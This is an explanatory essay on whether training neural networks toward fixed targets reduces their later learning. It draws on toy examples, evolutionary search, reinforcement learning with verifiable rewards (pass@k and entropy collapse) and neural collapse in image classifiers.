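# The cost to later learning of training AI models toward a fixed target

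## The worry and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. *Training* is a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to an outcome the developers have chosen, such as the right label for each photograph or a high rating from a human judge. A *fixed target* is an outcome that developers set before training and use to score every adjustment. It can be a label, a reward, a way of behaving, or a list of knowledge that the trained network should lack.

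Some researchers suspect that training a model toward a fixed target impairs its later learning. A network trained hard toward one outcome may settle on whatever produces that outcome and lose internal features or learning capacity that a different task would require. Nobody would notice as long as the task stayed the same, but developers retrain models on new data, adapt them to new uses, and sometimes try to remove abilities they consider dangerous.

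### How a network learns

A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit combines signals from the layer before, and the weights set the strength of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model, where early layers may come to detect edges and deeper layers may combine them into faces or objects. Programmers don't code these detectors, which emerge as training adjusts the weights.

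Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the target. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Part of the worry is that a weight doesn't move if changing it slightly would leave the loss the same, and that all the weights stop moving once the loss reaches its minimum, even if the network could have learned much more from the same data.

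Language models go through more than one stage of training. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, they learn to predict text from an enormous collection. The result is a base model, which completes text but does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). *Fine-tuning* is shorter and uses narrower material, for instance instructions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely. When the reward comes from human preferences, people compare and rank outputs, developers train a separate reward model on thousands of those comparisons, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward instead.

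These targets are all fixed, but some are narrower than others. Almost any piece of knowledge helps to predict some sentence, so a text-prediction target rewards nearly all knowledge. A target that rewards correct answers to one kind of question leaves out far more knowledge. The worry should therefore apply most to targets that are narrow as well as fixed.

### What a network represents

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." To find out what a network has learned, researchers look at its activity. Each input gives every unit in a layer a value, and together these values are the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. They are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A *feature* is a part of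 the representation that tracks one property of the input, and it is often a direction in this space. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the furrier the input, the further its point lies along the furriness direction.

Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. A feature's activity must affect behaviour as well as predict the presence of some concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Strengthening it steered the model's text toward the bridge.

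Some language models encode the days of the week as a circle rather than a straight line, and whether a feature seems to be present at all can depend on how researchers look for it. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on games of Othello. Researchers studied it with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity. Probes trained to tell white pieces from black reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The network had encoded who owned each piece relative to whose turn it was. A feature that a network seems to have discarded may therefore still be there in a form the researchers didn't test for. That form may be hard to find because, as Barez and colleagues stress, some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural human description.

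### The argument in four premises

With these terms the worry becomes an argument.

1. A fixed target decides which features training keeps.
2. Some of the features it discards would have helped with later tasks.
3. Later training cannot cheaply make good what has gone.
4. Designers cannot tell in advance which features later tasks will need.

The argument needs all four. Without the second, discarding features would be harmless. If later training could easily restore them, losing them wouldn't matter, and if designers knew what was coming, they could write it into the target.

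Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, come close to premises 1, 2 and 4. By their measure, a feature adds information to a set of others, on a given body of data, if including it lowers the best error that a simple classifier can reach with the set. A feature may therefore add nothing on the training data but a great deal on other data. They argue that optimisation does not favour accumulating such a feature, since it does not improve training performance. Because nobody can know which features will be useful on new data, they think it wise to keep them all, and warn against "premature feature selection". Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose a related hypothesis, that training on a single objective leaves representations fractured and tangled, which concerns disorder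 more than missing features.

The *epistemic cost* of a fixed target, its cost in knowledge, has two senses. For the model, it is a reduction in what the model can still learn. For people, it is whatever they could have learned from features the model lost or never formed. Both costs appear in the concept bottleneck model, a network that must route its computation through a list of concepts people wrote beforehand. Such a network cannot discover a feature outside the list, according to Barez and colleagues, and its accuracy falls when the list omits something relevant. Its explanations therefore use only concepts its designers already had.

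There is little evidence for the human sense. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, wants to steer what a model learns from each piece of training data. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* speaks of learning from models "where they have something to teach us" and cites work on Alzheimer's disease and on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system. But it mentions these examples only in passing and does not compare a tightly trained model with a loosely trained one. This kind of cost can exist only if people can learn from models, but knowing that they can tells us little about its size.

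### Two inputs and one answer

A small example illustrates the premises. A model predicts a room's temperature, y, from the readings of two thermometers in the room, x1 and x2. Throughout training, both readings equal y. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, where w1 and w2 are its only weights. If the readings are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is half the average squared error, then the loss equals ½(w1 + w2 − 1)².

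The loss is zero for any pair of weights that adds up to 1. Its slope with respect to each weight is w1 + w2 − 1, so gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both by the same amount at each step. With a step size of 0.1, they go to (0.1, 0.1), then (0.18, 0.18), then (0.244, 0.244), and approach (1/2, 1/2). If the designers forbid the use of x2, w2 stays at 0 and w1 climbs to 1, so the model ends at (1, 0), also with zero training error.

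Then someone moves the thermometers into different rooms. The readings become independent, still with mean 0 and variance 1, and y is the temperature in one of the rooms. If y = x2, the model with weights (1/2, 1/2) is off by half the difference between the readings, so its average squared error is 1/2. The model with weights (1, 0) is off by the whole difference, so its error is 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering 0. If y = x1, the errors are 1/2 and 0, and the designers were right to forbid x2.

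So whether tight specification helps or harms depends on which change comes, and the example lets us roughly quantify premise 4. If p is the probability that the answer will follow x2, the restricted model has an expected error of 2p, while the even split has an error of 1/2 either way. Restriction therefore has the lower expected error when p is below 1/4. Designers can justify a tight target without being certain about the future if they are confident enough that what they exclude will not matter.

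The even split comes from the starting point and the algorithm. It can be read as a hedge, in line with an old principle that *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) appeals to: without complete knowledge, belief should spread across all the possibilities that fit the available information. But the loss does not require a hedge. Gruber and Avron (2024) prove in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* that gradient descent on problems of this type, if it starts from zero and converges, reaches the solution with the smallest weights overall. From another start, whatever part of the initial weights has no effect on the training outputs remains at the end. For example, if the thermometer model starts at (0.3, −0.1), it finishes at (0.7, 0.3). *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that a method that adjusts one weight at a time may arrive at a different solution.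 Here, such a method could set w1 to 1, find no error left to correct, and stop at (1, 0), even though the model was free to use x2.

Deep networks often don't hedge this well. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pictures in which two properties, such as shape and colour, predicted the label equally well. The property that was easier to read from the network before training was always much easier to read afterwards. In some layers of one network, the other property became harder to read than it had been before training. Real training may therefore favour one property over the other, which (1/2, 1/2) avoids, simply because that property is easier to read.

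This counts against a simple reading of premise 1, because the target is not the only thing that determines how a trained model behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. In their experiments, models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed behaved differently under stress tests. They recommend more constraint, tailored to the application, which is the opposite of what the worry suggests. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the point to alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Two networks with the same training performance can compute their answers in fundamentally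 different ways and so behave differently on new inputs, and one of those ways may be what the developers intended while the other is not. Anyone who argues for a loose target has to accept that it leaves the choice between them to chance and to whichever is easier to learn.

### Unused and removed features

The restricted thermometer model did badly when y = x2, but that does not by itself establish premise 3. Suppose the designers remove the restriction and train the model again on data where y = x2. The weights move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the error falls to 0. The model with the even split also reaches these weights. With a step size of 0.1, the restricted model stays about seven steps behind it, and this delay is the restriction's only lasting effect. In this case x2 was *unused*, meaning that the input still reached the model and further training could teach the model to use it.

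If someone takes the thermometer away, x2 is no longer available, and the feature has been *removed*. The most that training can then do is teach the model to ignore x1, so the lowest possible error is 1.

The boundary is less sharp in a real network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how cleanly a layer encodes a feature from how well later layers read it. If the encoding is intact but has shifted, and later layers misread it, realigning those layers repairs the damage. If the encoding has faded or come to overlap with those of other features, later layers cannot recover what is missing. In the example, overlap corresponds to a layer that passes on only the sum x1 + x2. The best prediction of x2 is then half the sum, with an error of 1/2, midway between the errors in the unused and removed cases.

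| Model after training | Error in training | Error if y = x1 | Error if y = x2 | Error if y = x2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2), both inputs available | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2), only the sum passed on | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0), x2 unused | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0), x2 removed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Masip and colleagues limit their claim to *later* layers. If the raw input still carries the information, retraining the earlier layers might rebuild the feature. So for most networks, premise 3 is more about how much retraining this would take than whether it is possible. In the simplified model that Masip and colleagues analyse, a feature that the new task never activates stays unchanged under plain gradient descent, but fades if training also uses weight decay, a common routine that shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

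Experiments on images suggest that many features that seem lost are only unused. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where the background always matched the bird. On test pictures that included mismatches, its accuracy on the worst-affected group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, about as good as a network trained on balanced pictures. This shows that the network had learned to recognise the birds but relied on the backgrounds when they were present. In related cases, retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set restored most of the lost accuracy.

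That network had been pretrained on a large general image collection, so some of its knowledge of birds may have predated the misleading pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on composite images, with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, both of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied wholly on the digit. The researchers could still identify the bottom half from the networks' internal activity when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not with high accuracy when it showed a photograph of a car or a truck. The harder the unused feature was, and the more perfectly the shortcut predicted the label, the less well the networks learned that feature.

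### Three things an experiment can measure

"Cost" here can mean a loss of adaptability, robustness or retained capability. *Adaptability* is how far and how fast a trained model improves on new data under a fixed training budget. *Robustness* is how well the model performs, without further training, on inputs that differ from its training data. A *retained capability* is an ability that developers intend to preserve when they suppress something else.

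These can differ. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) measured two of them separately by altering one object in a scene and testing a predictor before and after retraining it on such scenes. Retraining brought no significant improvement, so in that setting a test of robustness gave roughly the same answer as a test of adaptability. In the thermometer example, the two tests give different answers. Immediately after the move, the model that had left x2 unused and the one that had lost it both have an error of 2, and only retraining distinguishes them.

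Keeping old abilities can also conflict with gaining new ones. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) calls this trade-off by its usual name, the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Catastrophic forgetting* happens when a network loses old abilities as it trains on something new. *Loss of plasticity* happens when earlier training makes a network worse at learning new data, though the network may still perform its old tasks perfectly. All four models in the table have zero error on the original task, so they would all pass a test of retained capability, including the model that can never learn to predict x2.

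## Premature convergence: when a search loses its variety too early

Unlike gradient descent, which improves one candidate solution at a time, an *evolutionary algorithm* works on a *population* of them. It scores every candidate with a *fitness function*, copies some with small random changes called mutations, and discards low scorers to make room. Sometimes the population fills up with copies of one mediocre candidate and stops improving. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes this as *premature convergence*, in which the population collapses to identical or very similar candidates before the algorithm has properly explored the alternatives.

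*Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) lists high selection pressure, a strong preference for the best-scoring candidates, as one of the primary causes of premature convergence. The worry about fixed targets is that a model in training could lose variety among its features too early, as a search does among its candidates.

### How copies take over

Sudholt analyzes a problem called TwoMax. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two best strings are all ones and all zeros, and the worst are half ones and half zeros. In each round the algorithm picks a parent at random, copies it while flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the lowest scorer with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

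In a population of ten 30-bit strings, some might start with mostly zeros and others with mostly ones, and both groups improve. One string might then reach 30 zeros while the best string in the other group has 27 ones. If the algorithm picks the perfect string as a parent, the copy is exact with probability (29/30)^30, or about 0.36, and it replaces a weaker string. If the algorithm picks the string with 27 ones, the most likely improvement is to flip one of its three zeros and nothing else, with probability about 0.04. So the perfect string is duplicated roughly ten times as often as the other string improves. Each duplicate can also become a parent, so the duplicates spread faster, and the strings with mostly ones disappear before any of them reaches 30 ones.

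After that, the algorithm can produce the all-ones string only by flipping all 30 bits at once, which has a probability below one in 10^44. Any smaller change lowers the score, so the algorithm rejects it. Banning duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the population fills up with near-copies that have 29 zeros. *Deterministic crowding* does work, because each copy competes only with its own parent. Ten lines of descent then evolve separately, and by Sudholt's bound they have at least a 99.8% chance of ending up with both perfect strings. Both versions use the same fitness function, so the selection method caused the loss of variety.

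Whether the lost variety matters depends on whether an uphill path leads from where the search has settled to the new target. Both perfect strings score 30, so the population has lost nothing by the original target. Suppose the designers later add a bonus for all ones and leave the other scores alone. A population of zeros is then stuck, while one that had kept members on both sides would find the new best string at once. But if the designers decide to count only ones, every flipped zero raises the score, and the population of zeros climbs to the new target one bit at a time. Premise 3, that later training cannot easily restore what was lost, holds in the first case but not in the second.

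### Objectives that mislead a search

A narrow search can also miss its original target. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, so the wearer must first push the fingers further in to get free. A search that rewards only outward movement discards this necessary step. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate steps *stepping stones*, and they call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective won't solve it in a reasonable time. Because this definition depends on the search's outcome, it doesn't help designers recognise a deceptive objective before they have tried it.

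Their alternative, *novelty search*, drops the objective from selection and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate is its average distance, in some measure of behaviour, from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The algorithm still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but uses this check only to end the search.

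Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot using six distance sensors and a four-part compass that pointed toward the goal. One version of the algorithm rewarded networks for ending close to the goal, a second for ending where earlier robots had not, and a third scored them at random. The versions were otherwise identical. The researchers ran each one 40 times on two mazes with dead ends near the goal.

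On the easier maze, the goal-seeking and novelty-seeking versions succeeded in every run, but the goal-seeking version needed about three times as many trials on average (56,334 against 18,274). Random scoring succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, which Lehman and Stanley had built to be more deceptive, the novelty-seeking version succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, the goal-seeking version in 3, and random scoring in 4. Scoring by closeness to the goal therefore helped on the easier maze but did no better than random scoring on the harder one.

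Novelty search also has limits. When the researchers removed two outer walls from the harder maze, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the goal-seeking version, presumably because a robot could always end up somewhere new in the empty space outside. Designers also have to specify what counts as different, although this is a looser specification than a goal. The method worked almost every time when it compared robots by their final positions, even when the researchers rounded those positions to a coarse grid. It succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs when it compared them by distance from the goal, which made all points on a circle around the goal count as the same behaviour. Novelty search's advantage over goal-seeking extends beyond mazes. In a simulation of two-legged walking, networks evolved for novelty walked an average of 4.04 metres over 50 runs, compared with 2.88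 metres for networks evolved for distance.

An editorial in *BioData Mining*, *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* (2018), objects that novelty search has no built-in incentive to find the best solution efficiently, or at all. A fitness function usually both guides the search and judges the final result, and the editorial proposes separating these two jobs. Designers could then keep a fixed goal for judging the result without scoring every step against it.

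### Evolving known pictures again

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, wanted targets that the algorithm could certainly reach. They took six published pictures from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like and building on each other's results. A small network draws each picture. They made each of the six a target for the software that had evolved it, and replaced human choice with an automatic score for resemblance. They ran the search 20 times per picture, for up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of the website's 15.

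| Target picture | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

A poor measure of resemblance could have caused these failures, so Woolley and Stanley tested the measure on the simplest picture. They supplied the correct network structure and left only five connection weights to evolve, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. In their view, the searches failed because a picture's ancestors don't look like it. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a donut and a dish, and visitors had kept these pictures because they liked them. A more accurate measure of resemblance to a skull would have given those ancestors even lower scores.

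The experiment supports less than its title promises, because the targets were chosen after the fact. Picbreeder's visitors produced a skull once, without aiming for it, and Woolley and Stanley concede that re-evolving it from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. They compared the chance of hitting one named picture with the near-certainty that visitors would produce something interesting. That establishes that a short route to the skull existed and that scoring by resemblance didn't find it. It doesn't establish that a search without a target would reach a given picture more often, which is what designers who need one particular outcome would want to know. (The successful runs also ended with larger networks than the originals, but that concerns internal structure, not lost variety.)

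### Why gradient descent is different

None of these experiments trained a network by gradient descent, and there are good reasons to doubt that their results apply to networks trained that way. An evolutionary algorithm finds improvements by trying random changes, so it depends on the variants in its population. Gradient descent calculates its next step and has no population whose variety could be lost.

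Traps also become rarer as the number of weights grows, so a two-dimensional maze with walls is a poor model of the search in a large network. A search that only moves downhill gets stuck only where the loss rises in every direction. If the slope at a point is zero and the loss is equally likely to curve up or down in each of n independent directions, the chance that it curves up in all of them is 1/2^n. That is about one in a million for 20 directions, and large networks have billions of weights. Directions in a real network are not independent, so the calculation shows only a tendency.

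The objection deals only with traps, though, and a network can ignore a useful feature without being in one. The thermometer model with weights (1, 0) already had zero loss, so using x2 could not have lowered it. Having many dimensions makes it easier for a network to fit its target but doesn't change what the target is.

The objection is weaker still for reinforcement learning. A network that learns to label photographs receives the right label for every photograph, whatever it guessed. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score only for answers it produced itself. If it never produces a kind of answer, training provides no information about whether that answer would have been right. So the answers a model still produces matter much as the variants left in a population do.

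### Pass@k and entropy

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, an automatic check gives each of the model's answers 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the *tokens*, or pieces of words, in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage.

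*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows which problems the model can solve at least once in that many attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.3 per attempt and problem B with probability 0.05. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

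| Average over A and B | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| Pass@4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Pass@5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pass@64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Training more than doubles accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1), but the base model does better when both models get five or more attempts. A developer who tracked only pass@1 would see an improvement and miss the loss of B.

The 0 is a simplification because, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. If training lowers the chance of solving B to 0.001, pass@64 on B is 6%, but pass@8192 is over 99.9%. The ability is then unused, in the sense of the thermometer example, and the model will show it if given enough attempts.

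The lost ability may still be hard to train back. With eight answers per problem, the base model has a 34% chance of solving B at least once. At a success rate of 0.001, the chance is 0.8%. When all eight answers fail, they all score 0, so all advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. The ability is therefore easy to recover by sampling thousands of answers but hard to recover by continuing training in the ordinary way.

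Researchers often track narrowing by measuring *entropy*, which is how spread out a probability distribution is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With two options, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.33 at 90% to 10%, and 0 if one is certain. A model's *policy entropy* is the average entropy over the tokens in its answers. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO. Its policy entropy began at about 0.25, fell sharply within the first 50 training steps, and soon came close to zero, a pattern called *entropy collapse*.

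Cui and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the fall, which Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) restate in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. For a simplified model in which every choice has its own adjustable number, one training step of size η changes the entropy by roughly

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p·A)

where p is the probability of a token and A is its advantage. The covariance is positive when the tokens the model already favours also tend to earn above-average rewards, and entropy then falls. It rises when rare tokens earn more. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, report a further finding by Cui and colleagues: a small share of token updates, those with very large covariance, accounts for the decline.

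*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why collapse is easier to start than to reverse. Rewarding a likely token tends to narrow the distribution, and rewarding an unlikely one widens it, but a model samples likely tokens far more often. The same feedback occurs in a search on TwoMax, because each copy of the leading string makes another copy more likely.

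### What trained models gained and lost

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models show the same crossover as the example. They compared base models (mainly Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but also LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion) with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

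With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition set, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but luck probably doesn't explain most of the base models' coverage. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely and adds no fundamentally new ones. Models that learned from a stronger model's answers did acquire new patterns of reasoning.

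An average can hide which problems a model gained or lost the ability to solve, so Wu and colleagues counted them individually. Their main case was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. Its second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved in up to thousands of attempts, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems at least once in 8,192 attempts (pass@8192), while ProRL's first version solved 83.3%. That test has only 30 problems, so the gap is three problems.

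Some of these gains and losses are noise. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail every attempt in more than a third of 8,192-attempt tests, so even two identical models would appear to differ. But noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and the split here is 175 to 48. The imbalance is smaller for larger models. Phi4-Reason-Plus, which has 14 billion parameters, lost 23 questions and gained 16, a difference that chance could easily produce.

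The benefits were often much larger than the losses. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led by 28% to 4% at the first attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024 attempts.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in two ways on the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. Both methods train toward a target that developers fix in advance, so a fixed target can't be the whole cause. The source of the answers more likely explains the difference, because a worked solution can show the model something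 it would hardly ever have written itself.

### Replies from longer training, entropy control and evolution strategies

ProRL's developers dispute the pessimistic reading. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), they argue that, given enough time and unfamiliar kinds of reasoning task, reinforcement learning finds solution paths that the base model lacks entirely. The counts by Wu and colleagues partly support this. Of the 48 questions that ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three puzzle tasks it kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, and on two benchmarks the number of solvable problems rose at first, then fell below its starting level as training continued.

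Another reply is that pass@k overrates base models by counting their lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) cites a trained model whose pass@k advantage persists as k grows on LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of recent programming problems where a lucky guess rarely passes the tests. This result counts against any claim that narrowing is universal. But lucky guessing doesn't explain the mathematics results, where Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand.

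Other researchers accept that narrowing happens and try to prevent it. A common remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, but Xu and colleagues criticise this for raising entropy indiscriminately. Their method separates the updates in each batch that raise entropy from those that lower it, then rescales the two groups until they roughly cancel. They report more stable training and better final results on six mathematics benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when only one group is kept. With only the updates that raise entropy, the model explored but its reward suffered. Keeping only those that lower entropy made reward rise quickly at first, but the model then largely stopped exploring. These results suggest that some narrowing is part of how the model learns the task.

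Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with *evolution strategies*, using the same rewards and the same amount of computation for both. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a model's weights, score each copy, and move the weights toward the alterations that did well, so they keep a population of models rather than answers. After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. On average, evolution strategies beat both the base model and GRPO on these measures, while GRPO gained more on pass@1. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but this is still the cleanest evidence that narrowing depends on the search method as well as the target, as it did on TwoMax.

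Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, suggest that the narrowing is partly overfitting. Every ten steps of GRPO, they kept only the single largest component of the accumulated weight change. This clearly lowered the reward during training but barely changed accuracy on test problems. On this view, some of the reward in ordinary training comes from tuning the model's choice of answers too closely to the training problems. But in most of the models they examined, removing the other components lowered scores for general knowledge, following instructions and safety.

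### When lower entropy is harmless

The decline in entropy is an ambiguous sign. In the example with problems A and B, the entropy of the outcome, success or failure, falls from 0.61 to 0.33 on A because the model has learned to solve it, and from 0.20 to 0 on B because the model has lost the ability to solve it.

Yu and colleagues express the entropy of a model's complete answers to a problem as the sum of three parts: the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, the variety among correct answers weighted by how common correct answers are, and the variety among wrong answers weighted by how common wrong answers are. A fall in the third part alone does no harm. The second part can also shrink harmlessly if the model merely stops wording the same solution in different ways.

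They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of reinforcement learning. The versions that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate. One version drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it answered 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems correctly. In all the final models compared, failed attempts had higher entropy than successful ones, so much of the entropy that training removes may come from failed attempts. Wu and colleagues found that in some of their models, the entropy of individual tokens rose even as the final answers became less varied.

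But every final model for which Yu and colleagues could report the variety of solution methods had lost some of it. Models that kept more methods tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, though the researchers call this link exploratory and trained each version only once. Their results therefore undermine entropy as a measure of harm, but they don't show that the harm is absent. Pass@k and the number of distinct correct methods more closely measure what premise 2 is about, the loss of something a later task would need.

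### The open problems solved in 2026

The experiments behind this dispute used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In 2026, more capable models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

Open mathematical problems are a demanding test of coverage. A proof-checking program such as Lean can test every attempt, so one valid proof among thousands is enough, and pass@k for a large k matters more than pass@1. A model whose training had left it with only a few familiar lines of attack should do badly. Yet models have found proofs that mathematicians had missed for decades, despite any narrowing from training, so it is wrong to claim that current training confines models to routine solutions.

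It is harder to say how much of this is due to reinforcement learning, because little is public about how the companies trained these models. More is known about their predecessors. Xu and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-1.5 followed. The 2026 models presumably went through it too, and they probably also started from stronger base models than the ones in these experiments.

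A stronger base model would explain some of the new proofs even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common. To separate the effect of the base model from that of reinforcement learning, someone would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on the same open problems and with the same number of attempts.

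## What image classifiers discard when they fit their labels well

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test than reasoning models, because researchers can tighten the target while keeping the network and the pictures the same.

The *penultimate layer* of a classifier, the last one before the output, turns each image into a vector x. The output layer has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and computes a score, or *logit*, z_k = w_k·x + b_k. The *softmax* function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing each e^(z_k) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The usual loss, *softmax cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the network's probability for the correct class.

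This loss is still above zero when the network labels every picture correctly, because the probability of the right class can always move closer to 1. Training therefore keeps pushing that probability up. Differences between one dog and another don't help with that, so the last layers gradually lose them. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied networks that continued to train after they had labelled every training picture correctly. In the last layer, the representations of the pictures in each class converged on a single point, an effect the paper calls *neural collapse*.

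*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) lists four properties of a collapsed layer. All members of a class are represented by the same point, the class mean. The class means are separated by equal angles that are as large as possible, the output weights line up with those means, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from their common centre, is −1/(K − 1). Three means, for example, form an equilateral triangle. The K means span only K − 1 dimensions, so a fully collapsed ten-class network with 512 units in its penultimate layer would use only nine dimensions.

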